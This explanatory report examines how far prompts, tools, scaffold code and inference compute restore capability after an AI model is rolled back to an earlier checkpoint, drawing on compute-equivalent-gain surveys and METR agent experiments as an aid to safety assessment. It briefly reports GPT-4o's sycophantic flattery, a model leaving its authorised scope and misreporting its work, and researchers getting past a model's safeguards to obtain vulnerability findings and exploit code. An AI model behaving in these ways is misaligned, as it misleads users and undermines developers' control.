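# How much capability scaffolding and extra inference compute restore after an AI model is rolled back to an earlier checkpoint

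## What a weight rollback reverts and what it leaves in place

A weight rollback replaces an AI model's current weights with a copy that its developer saved earlier. It can undo a faulty update, and it is an obvious remedy for a model that turns out to be too capable at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. It is less clear how much capability a rollback removes, because it changes only the weights. The instructions, tools, programs and computing budgets that engineers have introduced since the earlier copy was new remain available, and with them the earlier model may do considerably better than it did at release.

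### Weights, checkpoints and scaffolds

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers, many billions of them in the largest models, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. OpenAI starts with a base model, produced by a very large first training run. It fine-tunes this model by training it further on a much smaller set of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own responses to prompts and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Everything after the first run is called post-training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process.

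Loading an older checkpoint reverts only the weights. Weights alone only turn input text into output text. Opening a file, running a program or carrying a note from one step to the next takes other software, the scaffold (many sources say "harness"), which turns the model into an agent that can work through a long task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into seven layers: the agent's environment, its tools, the policy for filling the model's input, the loop that orders steps and retries, the logs, the checks on output, and the permissions. According to the paper, the model receives only the part of a task's state that the scaffold places in its input, and it keeps no memory between steps except what the scaffold puts back there.

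A comparison by Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, is useful here. The weights are a craftsman's hands and the scaffold is the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands reach further, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes the hands more dexterous. A rollback exchanges the hands and leaves the workshop as it was, with everything that has accumulated in it:

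| What stays | What it consists of | How it can help an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions and worked examples in the model's input | Advice that engineers wrote to prevent a newer model's mistakes can prevent an older model's too |
| Tools | Browsers, search engines, code interpreters, and descriptions of how to call them | The model can take actions that were unavailable when it was new |
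| Scaffold code | The loop that plans, calls tools, retries after errors and stops | A run can survive errors that once ended it |
| Memory files | Notes, records of past tasks, stored solutions | The earlier model can read what a later model worked out |
| Selection methods | Tests, votes or verifiers that pick one answer from several | One good attempt among many is enough, if the method finds it |
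| Token budgets | The maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the model may process on a task | Longer attempts, or more of them |

Much of what a weight rollback leaves in place is ordinary text. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to rewrite the scaffold of a Salesforce agent while keeping the underlying model fixed. For tasks in a web browser, the original prompt told the agent to make the requested change, take a screenshot and stop. The rewritten prompt tells it to check both the visible page and the application's stored data, and to reload the page to confirm that the change has lasted. An earlier checkpoint in the same agent would receive the new prompt with its next task, but testing would be needed to find out whether it could follow the instructions.

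Light fine-tuning is a borderline case. It can also improve an earlier model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper expresses the value of such enhancements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much. But fine-tuning produces new weights, so the result is no longer the checkpoint the developer restored. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also distinguish methods that change the model from those that don't. Extra inference compute, meaning computation at the time of use, searches among the results that a model and its scaffold already allow, while training during use changes the model. Rewriting the scaffold extends what the agent can do without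 changing the model, so an auditor who looks only for changed weights will miss it. The gains at issue after a rollback are those that leave the earlier model's weights unchanged. These include gains from a separately trained verifier, which has its own weights and is not affected by the rollback of the main model.

### A rollback made for behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released over 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. On Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because every such update involves new post-training,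 this restored earlier weights.

OpenAI rolled back the GPT‑4o update because of sycophancy, not capability. According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours, while reverting the weights took a day. It had also found that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Reverting the weights leaves those memories in place. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, listed further work on both training and system prompts as steps beyond the rollback.

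As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have announced rolling back a model's weights to remove a capability. This is only limited evidence that none has, because a company could do it internally without telling anyone. *Deployment Corrections (2023)*, an incident-response framework for advanced models, had already recommended that developers prepare to correct models after release, including when the danger comes from later improvements to a deployed model's performance.

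The closest public cases to a weight rollback involved decisions about access or release, and neither developer replaced newer weights with older ones. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because it was too good at finding software flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's failure to stay within its authorised scope and the way it reported its work to users.

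A third, closer case bears on what a rollback could have achieved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, after the US government placed export controls on them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, produce code showing how to exploit one. Access returned by 1 July. The company's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks such requests.

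According to Anthropic, the older models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If its findings are right, going back to any of those models would not have removed the behaviour that prompted the suspension. Under the new arrangement, when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which resembles a rollback for that single request.

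### The recovered share

To put a number on what comes back, let S(model, scaffold) be the score that a model reaches with a given scaffold on a fixed set of tasks. "Scaffold" is shorthand here for everything outside the weights, token budget and selection method included. The original scaffold is the one that developers used when the earlier model was new, and the current scaffold is the one they use now. Two models and two scaffolds make four combinations, shown here with invented scores:

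| | Original scaffold | Current scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 30 | 45 |
| Later model | not needed for the formula | 70 |

The recovered share is the part of the gap between the old system and the new one that the earlier model regains through the current scaffold:

Recovered share = [S(earlier, current) − S(earlier, original)] / [S(later, current) − S(earlier, original)]

The invented scores give (45 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 15/40 = 37.5%. The later system scored 40 points higher than the earlier one, and 15 of those points return without changing the earlier model's weights.

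A share of zero means the current scaffold gives the earlier model no gain, and a share of 100% means the earlier model catches up completely. The share can also be negative. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that a scaffold tuned around one model gave a lower score with another, and *What Does a Harness Buy? (2026)* likewise finds effects on coding tasks that are specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold. A newer scaffold therefore may not help an older model.

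The measure is sensitive to noise and to task difficulty. In the example, one point of error in the middle score moves the share by 2.5 percentage points, and agent scores often vary by several points from run to run. If the tasks are too easy for the later model, its score stops near the maximum, so the gap looks smaller than it is and the share comes out too high.

The formula does not use the later model with the original scaffold, but that combination is worth testing because it shows whether the current scaffold helps both models equally. Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard the full two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design for separating a model's contribution from a scaffold's, provided that the task order, execution environment, evaluation script, interface settings and stopping rules stay constant. A rollback test cannot hold the stopping rules constant. A rollback leaves the current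 budgets and stopping rules in place, so they should change together with the scaffold, while the tasks and grading stay the same. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) list the environment and the evaluator, along with the model, scaffold and inference budget, among the factors that shape an agent's score, and changing the environment or the evaluator would spoil the comparison.

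### The combination that is seldom measured

After a rollback, people use the earlier model with the current scaffold. A developer considering a rollback will usually have the 30 on file from the earlier model's release and the 70 from testing the model that caused the alarm, but it still has to measure the 45, the score for this combination. If it used the old test result as a forecast instead, the forecast in this example would be 15 points too low.

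Published work seldom reports this number. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the usual practice is to report a single score for each model on each benchmark, rarely disclosing the scaffold and almost never holding it constant across models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training events, such as the end of a post-training run. Putting an old checkpoint in a new scaffold is not a training event, so it would not usually prompt a new assessment.

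People who build scaffolds also have little reason to test them on older models. Zhang, Dai and colleagues applied their procedure to three recent models and moved one finished scaffold, unchanged, from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. But they say they have not measured how much of a scaffold's benefit survives a change of model, and they call that experiment cheap. They have in mind a change to a newer model, whereas studying a rollback would require moving the scaffold from a newer model to an older one.

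The formula can't be calculated without all three scores. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling (2026)* includes a small test of two models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, on planning tasks. Kimi K3 scored 0.049 higher with an automatically improved scaffold than without it, on tasks that weren't used to develop the scaffold. GLM 5.3 ran only with the improved scaffold and scored 0.488. That was 0.037 above Kimi K3, but this is a difference between models, and the paper rightly does not use it to estimate how much GLM 5.3 gained from the scaffold.

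### Two questions about an earlier model

A developer that rolls back a model because of its capabilities may want to know whether the earlier model regains the level that caused concern, and how far it would still trail the later model if both had the same help. The recovered share alone is not enough to determine either. Suppose the concern begins at a score of 40. The earlier model scored 30 when it was new and scores 45 with the current scaffold, so the rollback has failed, even though the later model is still 25 points ahead. If the concern begins at 60, the rollback works for now, although the scores and the 37.5% recovered share are the same.

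*scBench-Long (2026)*, a benchmark of long analyses in single-cell biology, compares successive models on the same scaffolds. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted 21 tasks three times. With Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 1 task at least once and its successor GPT-5.5 solved 6. With a different scaffold, PI, both models solved 6 at least once, but GPT-5.4 was much less reliable. GPT-5.5 solved 3 tasks in at least two of the three attempts with PI, and GPT-5.4 solved none that often. The exact numbers mean little with so few tasks, but the gap between the models plainly depends on the scaffold and on whether one success in three attempts counts as solving a task.

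Two papers give reasons to expect that scaffolding will not close the whole capability gap left by a rollback. *HarnessX (2026)* describes a "scaffolding ceiling" for small models. Once the scaffold provides the right tools, information and sequence of steps, performance is limited by the model's ability to use them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues include the same idea in their theory as an assumption that the weights set an upper bound on quality, whatever the scaffold. They specify an experiment to test how far scaffolds alone extend what a fixed model can do, but they do not run it.

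Even if the earlier weights set a ceiling on capability, that ceiling settles the safety question only if it is below the level of concern, and no single test can locate it. The earlier model's score with today's scaffold is only a lower bound on the ceiling, because a better scaffold could later raise the score without any change to the weights.

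## A 2023 survey that priced enhancements in training compute

Few people run an old model in a new scaffold, so the first broad evidence on what that combination can do came from pooling results published for other purposes. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed fourteen techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They sorted the techniques into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolds, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one), and data for fine-tuning.

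The original papers used different tests, and a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics exam may represent a larger or smaller improvement than the same gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which they could do because models with more training compute do better on most benchmarks.

### How the compute-equivalent gain works

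The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

All the models should be trained as efficiently as their compute allows, since otherwise C and C′ would include waste.

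Step 3 is difficult because it requires a series of models of different sizes. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique had outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model used 20 times as much training compute, the gain is more than 20, because even that much extra compute did not match the technique. Such a comparison gives only a minimum for the gain, so most of the survey's figures are lower bounds. Where the smaller model fell just short, they used the compute ratio as a rough estimate. Where they had results for at least three sizes, they could fit a curve of score against compute.

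Such a lower bound holds only for the benchmark it comes from. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well, and the survey kept the highest ratio it found on each one. "Over 20" can therefore be a conservative estimate for one benchmark but far too high for the average task.

### One estimate in full: Toolformer

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Its developers made it by fine-tuning an existing model, GPT-J, to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar.

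Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 260 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, around 0.1% of the original training.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 20 times Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²². Toolformer outscored it on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those benchmarks is over 20. On question answering, the survey compares Toolformer with OPT-66B, which took about 7 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, and the gain is over 7. Toolformer could call a translator but showed no significant improvement in translation, so the gain there is about 1.

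GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different model families, so some of the difference between them may be unrelated to tools. Toolformer also doesn't represent a pure rollback, because it is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J. A developer that went back to plain GPT-J would still have the calculator and the search engine, but the model would no longer be trained to know when to call them.

### What the techniques cost

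Davidson and colleagues estimate that a typical enhancement improves performance on relevant benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The selection here also lists the compute each technique requires up front, as a share of the original training compute, and the extra compute it requires each time someone uses the model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Inference cost, as a multiple | Answering model's weights unchanged? |
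|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the input | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 | Yes |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 | Yes |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems | None | About 80 | Yes |
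| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 | Yes, but the verifier is itself a fine-tuned model |
| WebGPT: answering questions with a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 | No |
| Toolformer | 1 to over 20 | About 0.1% | 1 | No |

The techniques that still work after a rollback all make the model cost more to run. LATS, for example, tries five options at each step, goes up to eight steps deep, and calls the model twice per option, once to act and once to reflect on the result. One call therefore becomes up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80. That increase would be a heavy burden for a service with millions of users, but it hardly matters to one person who wants one dangerous result, because a single use costs so little compared with training a model. The later evidence on token budgets bears on how far inference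 compute can substitute for training compute.

Drawing more samples can also substitute for a larger model. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, generates many candidate programs and filters them. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem outscored one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates per problem. The larger version used about 100 times as much training compute.

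The WebGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures the benefit of more training in browsing, not of access to a browser. It comes from comparing models fine-tuned on different numbers of human browsing demonstrations, and an eightfold increase in demonstrations helped more than a 13-fold increase in model size.

LATS comes closest to a test of a rollback. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold outscored its successor, GPT-4, with ordinary few-shot prompting. If a developer had rolled back from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 to remove GPT-4's programming ability, as measured with that prompting, LATS would have restored all of it on this benchmark. But compute-equivalent gains generally compare an improved smaller model with an unimproved larger one. This comparison doesn't include GPT-4 with LATS, so the gap between the two models when both use the scaffold is unknown. The estimated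 tenfold gain is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute for either model and the survey relied on outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

### Converting a gain into years

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, and one of the survey's authors worked there. At that rate, a gain of G equals ln G / ln 5 years of growth, so a gain of 5 equals one year and a gain of 20 equals 1.86 years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which puts a gain of 20 between 1.7 and 2.2 years.

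A scaffold with a gain of 20 cancels a rollback of well under two years, because developers also find better training methods that let later models gain more from each unit of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Ho and colleagues (2024) for the standard estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of 3 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that makes a year of progress equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. A gain of 5 then corresponds to about seven months of progress and a gain of 20 to about thirteen.

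The post's own estimate is much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. This is how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. The estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, so using it here would count some enhancements twice, but it suggests that thirteen months may still be too long.

The gains are also narrow, whereas additional training compute improves a model at most things. Toolformer's gain of over 20 on date questions does not carry over to translation. An earlier model with such tools would match a much later one on some tasks and perform no better than before on others. The effect on safety depends on which tasks improve, and a rollback fails if the dangerous task is among them.

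### How well the figures hold up

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. Their estimate for chain of thought, for example, changed considerably when they re-examined it. The original figure of about 9 came from Google's PaLM models. On a set of school mathematics problems, chain of thought had helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than a model trained with that much compute should have been, which inflated the estimated gain from chain of thought.

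In an appendix, the survey recalculates the gain using results that Tamera Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for models that were probably better trained. On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1.2 and 2. That is six weeks to five months of compute growth, whereas the first estimate implied well over a year. The eighth benchmark, made up of algebra problems, gave a meaningless value of 0.05 because the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one.

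The drop may reflect the choice of benchmarks as well as better training, since most of the eight involve little mathematics. *To CoT or Not to CoT*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, finds that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The older, higher figure may therefore be more accurate for arithmetic-heavy tasks.

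Estimates from fitted curves are less reliable than direct comparisons. The survey estimates that LATS improves scores on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, as much as a roughly 400-fold increase in training compute would. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 for roughly ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, ReAct, which at the same rate corresponds to a compute increase of 10^(39/15), or about 400 times. The curve is fitted to only two points, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain. Estimates also become very large when more training barely improves the score, because C′, the compute needed to match even a small improvement, is then enormous. A very high gain can therefore reflect how little scaling helps on a task more than how well the technique works.

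If stronger models gain more from scaffolding, a rolled-back model falls further behind its successor when both receive the same scaffold. Davidson and colleagues expected this pattern because few-shot prompting and chain of thought had helped large models more, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools at all. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from 72 runs in which a strong model wrote a scaffold for a weaker one. Scaffolding helped most where the weaker model made many correctable errors. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, and a scaffold could disturb behaviour that was already right. Both patterns may hold, since a model has to be good enough to follow a technique, but beyond that point a stronger model has fewer errors for the technique to correct. The newer result fits recent models better and suggests that an earlier checkpoint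 will often gain more points than its successor. The 2026 paper also reports that gains were weakest in the hardest reasoning, which a scaffold can't reduce to explicit rules.

### Techniques that have moved into the weights

Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first of these reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought on their own before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the effect of this change in terms of training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates across several models and benchmarks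 ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of 10, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

About half of this gain came from reasoning training and half from longer thinking at the time of use. The split depends on a guess that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before such training would remove the first half, but it is less clear how much of the second would remain. The developer could still let the older model write at length, but Epoch AI measured the benefit of long thinking on a model already trained for it.

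A checkpoint that already reasons gets little of the old gain from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) told a range of models to think step by step. Models without reasoning training improved modestly on average, while reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer to respond. A developer that rolls back from one 2026 model to another cannot count the gain of 9 again, because training has already built it into both models.

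Tool use was a separate experiment in Toolformer and WebGPT, but it too is now an ordinary part of post-training, so a recent checkpoint can already call a browser or run code. A newer scaffold can offer more tools or describe them better, but that probably adds less capability than learning to use tools in the first place.

Training does not seem to replace everything that a scaffold provides. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train student models to match, without a scaffold, a teacher model that used one. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it in every experiment. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. If an unproven assumption from complexity theory holds, a scaffold that carries out a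 search can solve problems that a model writing only a short chain of thought cannot. A recent checkpoint therefore probably has the most left to gain from scaffolds that run long searches.

### Combined gains and a forecast

A restored model would get all the newer techniques together, but the survey contains little information on how they combine. Its highest gains come from combinations, such as WebGPT with best-of-n selection, which had a gain of over 220 on a test of truthfulness. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless suspected diminishing returns, and one small case supports them. When AlphaCode's developers added six improvements in turn to a model with a billion parameters, its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but the first and last improvements each lowered it slightly.

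In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined gain from post-training enhancements in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk, and had stolen, leaked and openly released models in mind. They wanted to know how well a model from one year would perform with techniques from later years, which is also the question after a rollback.

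The survey first reduced each gain to a guess for an "average task". WebGPT's browsing was worth about 20 on question answering but helped with only some kinds of task, so it was entered as 8. The survey then combined similar techniques by multiplying the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a power between 0 and 1, which represents how much of the smaller gain remains when both are used. Toolformer has a gain of 7 and overlaps heavily with earlier tools, whose combined gain was 9, so the new total is 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16. The totals for the five groups were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. To combine the groups, the survey counted the largest in full and raised the others to the powers 0.6, 0.6², 0.6³ and 0.6⁴, where the 0.6 was again a judgement.

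Their trend line rises by a factor of 10 a year. The five totals multiply to about 45,000, or more than six and a half years of growth in training compute. Nobody can check this figure because no one has trained a model without the enhancements on that much more compute. Epoch AI makes the same point about very large gains in general, noting that the training runs they imply may be impossible because there isn't enough text to train on. The total also includes gains from fine-tuning, which a pure rollback excludes.

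Lifland, Becker and Campos called their write-up incomplete and its data insufficient, and asked for experiments on how techniques combine. Lifland revisited the estimate in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025) and advised taking it "very lightly". His best guess there for all software progress combined was a factor of 6.3 a year, which is lower than the earlier trend for enhancements alone. The forecast is useful mainly for defining the right quantity, because its estimate of that quantity is too uncertain to use in planning a rollback.

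### Agents without a price

Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for most scaffolds, because a bare language model can't browse the web, run code or store notes, however long its training. If a task requires such actions, no C′ exists and the ratio is undefined. LATS has a figure on HumanEval only because a bare model can also write the short programs in that benchmark. Breaking into a computer network does require such actions, as do many other tasks that might lead a developer to consider a rollback. Davidson and colleagues proposed comparing different agents on the same tasks instead, but noted that there was little data for this at the end of 2023.

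## METR's agents built on successive versions of GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the comparison of agents that Davidson and colleagues had called for three months earlier. In March 2024, it ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4 on the same set of tasks. METR wanted to know how large a safety margin to add to a test result, since the developer, or a thief who has stolen the weights, may later improve the agent. It measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4's performance as an agent, and how much its own engineers could add with better prompts and tools and more inference compute.

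### Four scaffolds and four models

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, build small web services, answer hard science questions using a browser, and estimate unknown quantities without internet access. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the final score's weight, programming and work on computer systems 36%, cybersecurity 2%, and AI research 1%. Cybersecurity had only two tasks, both easy, and AI research had one. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could process up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR meant this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by the time agents reached it.

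The four scaffolds roughly retrace METR's own progress over the preceding year:

- **Basic:** a short prompt and a loop in which the model can run system commands and Python code.
- **Chat:** a version that uses OpenAI's chat format and calls tools through its function-calling syntax.
- **All tools:** added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, along with revised prompts and sturdier code.
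- **All tools + RM:** at every step the model proposes eight actions, and a reward model picks one. METR trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. It roughly doubles the tokens used per step.

Three of the models were versions of GPT-4: the base model before any post-training, the version released in March 2023 (GPT-4-0314) and the June 2023 update (GPT-4-0613). The fourth was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so including it would have mixed the effects of post-training with those of new pretraining.

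METR gave most of its results in a chart. The table lists the combinations METR tested and the scores it gave in the text, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Basic | Chat | All tools | All tools + RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| GPT-4 base | 5 ± 2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4-0314 | tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
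| GPT-4-0613 | 30 ± 6% | tested | tested | 38 ± 6% |

With the basic scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding, according to METR. METR's own work on the scaffold added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gain would run from just below zero to about 16 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to about a 50% increase in the number of tasks completed.

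More elaborate software did not always help. METR also tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and the LangChain library's implementation of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

### What post-training added

The jump from 5% to 30% looks odd next to OpenAI's own figures. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. For example, the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose by 10 points, while the score on SAT mathematics fell by about 5.

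The likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. A multiple-choice exam requires only knowledge and a one-letter answer, while an agent has to follow instructions, keep to a format, notice errors and continue for many steps, and a base model has had little training in any of that. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as drawing out ability the base model already has. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributing most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training. A rollback between two such releases would mainly undo post-training, which was the larger of the two effects in METR's experiment.

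### The experiment as a rollback

If OpenAI had wanted to roll back GPT-4-0613 in early 2024, it could have returned to GPT-4-0314 or the base model. METR tested both only with the basic scaffold, so the formula for the recovered share lacks its middle score, the earlier model's score with the later scaffolds. If those scaffolds had added the same 8 points to the base model as to GPT-4-0613, the share would be 8 / (38 − 5), or about 24%. The true figure could be well above or below that. A base model makes many errors that a scaffold might correct, but it has had no training in the function-calling syntax that the later scaffolds use.

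GPT-3.5 Turbo is more informative because METR ran it with all four scaffolds. METR describes the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 under the full scaffold as comparable to the 26-point gain from post-training. If the gap is also 26 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 38 − 26 = 12%, which puts the earlier model with the full scaffold about 18 points behind GPT-4-0613 with the simplest one. This estimate is rough because it relies on reading "comparable" as "equal".

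It also puts an upper limit on the recovered share. If GPT-3.5 Turbo scored x% with the basic scaffold, the share is (12 − x) / (38 − x), which is largest when x is zero, at 12/38, or 32%. If the "comparable" score was actually six points higher, at 18%, the limit rises to 47%. On these tasks, a year of METR's scaffold work would therefore probably have restored less than half of the performance lost by rolling back from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

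This contrasts with the programming test on which GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4 with the help of LATS, the scaffold that searches through possible actions. When METR looked for stronger agents of this kind to compare with its own, it found that LATS and similar methods are designed for tasks where an agent can submit several answers and learn from each result, which METR's tasks don't allow. An earlier model's chance of catching up may therefore depend heavily on whether it gets feedback and can try again. Both are often possible when breaking into a computer system, since an attacker can usually see that an exploit has failed and try another.

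The reward model may also have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo less than one would after a real rollback. METR built each reward model from the same model that proposed the actions, so a reward model built from GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluated GPT-3.5 Turbo's proposals. A developer that rolled back to an older model could keep using a reward model built from the newer one, unless it withdrew that reward model too.

### METR's doubts about its estimates

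METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it chose tasks of a difficulty at which it expected its agents to perform differently. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent had some success, which may exaggerate differences between agents near GPT-4's level. Second, it spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the base model, so that model's 5% result is a poor guide to what it could do. Better prompts would shrink the measured gain from post-training, and newer sampling methods may improve a base model's performance further.

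The reasons the estimates might be too low bear more directly on safety. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 more for ordinary tasks than for dangerous ones, so easy improvements to dangerous abilities may remain. METR also used a somewhat arbitrary set of techniques and left out obvious ones, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, without full access to the weights. A pure rollback would not include fine-tuning the main model, but better access could also have improved the reward model.

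METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If METR had put equal effort into GPT-3.5 Turbo, that model might have done better, which would have narrowed the gap between the two. After a rollback, engineers would have good reason to make that effort, because they would have to work with the older model.

METR concluded that it is probably hard to increase an agent's capability dramatically once the developer has competently trained the model to work as an agent. It called this evidence tentative and expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It also thought significantly better results were probably possible, especially with access to the model's weights.

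### Claude Code and Codex against simple loops

The gain from scaffolding in 2024 might have been small because one small group had put limited effort into it. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had invested heavily in their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Some readers doubted METR's newer measurements because METR still used its own simple scaffolds. Nikola Jurkovic tested this objection in February 2026 in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough and sometimes speculative research updates.

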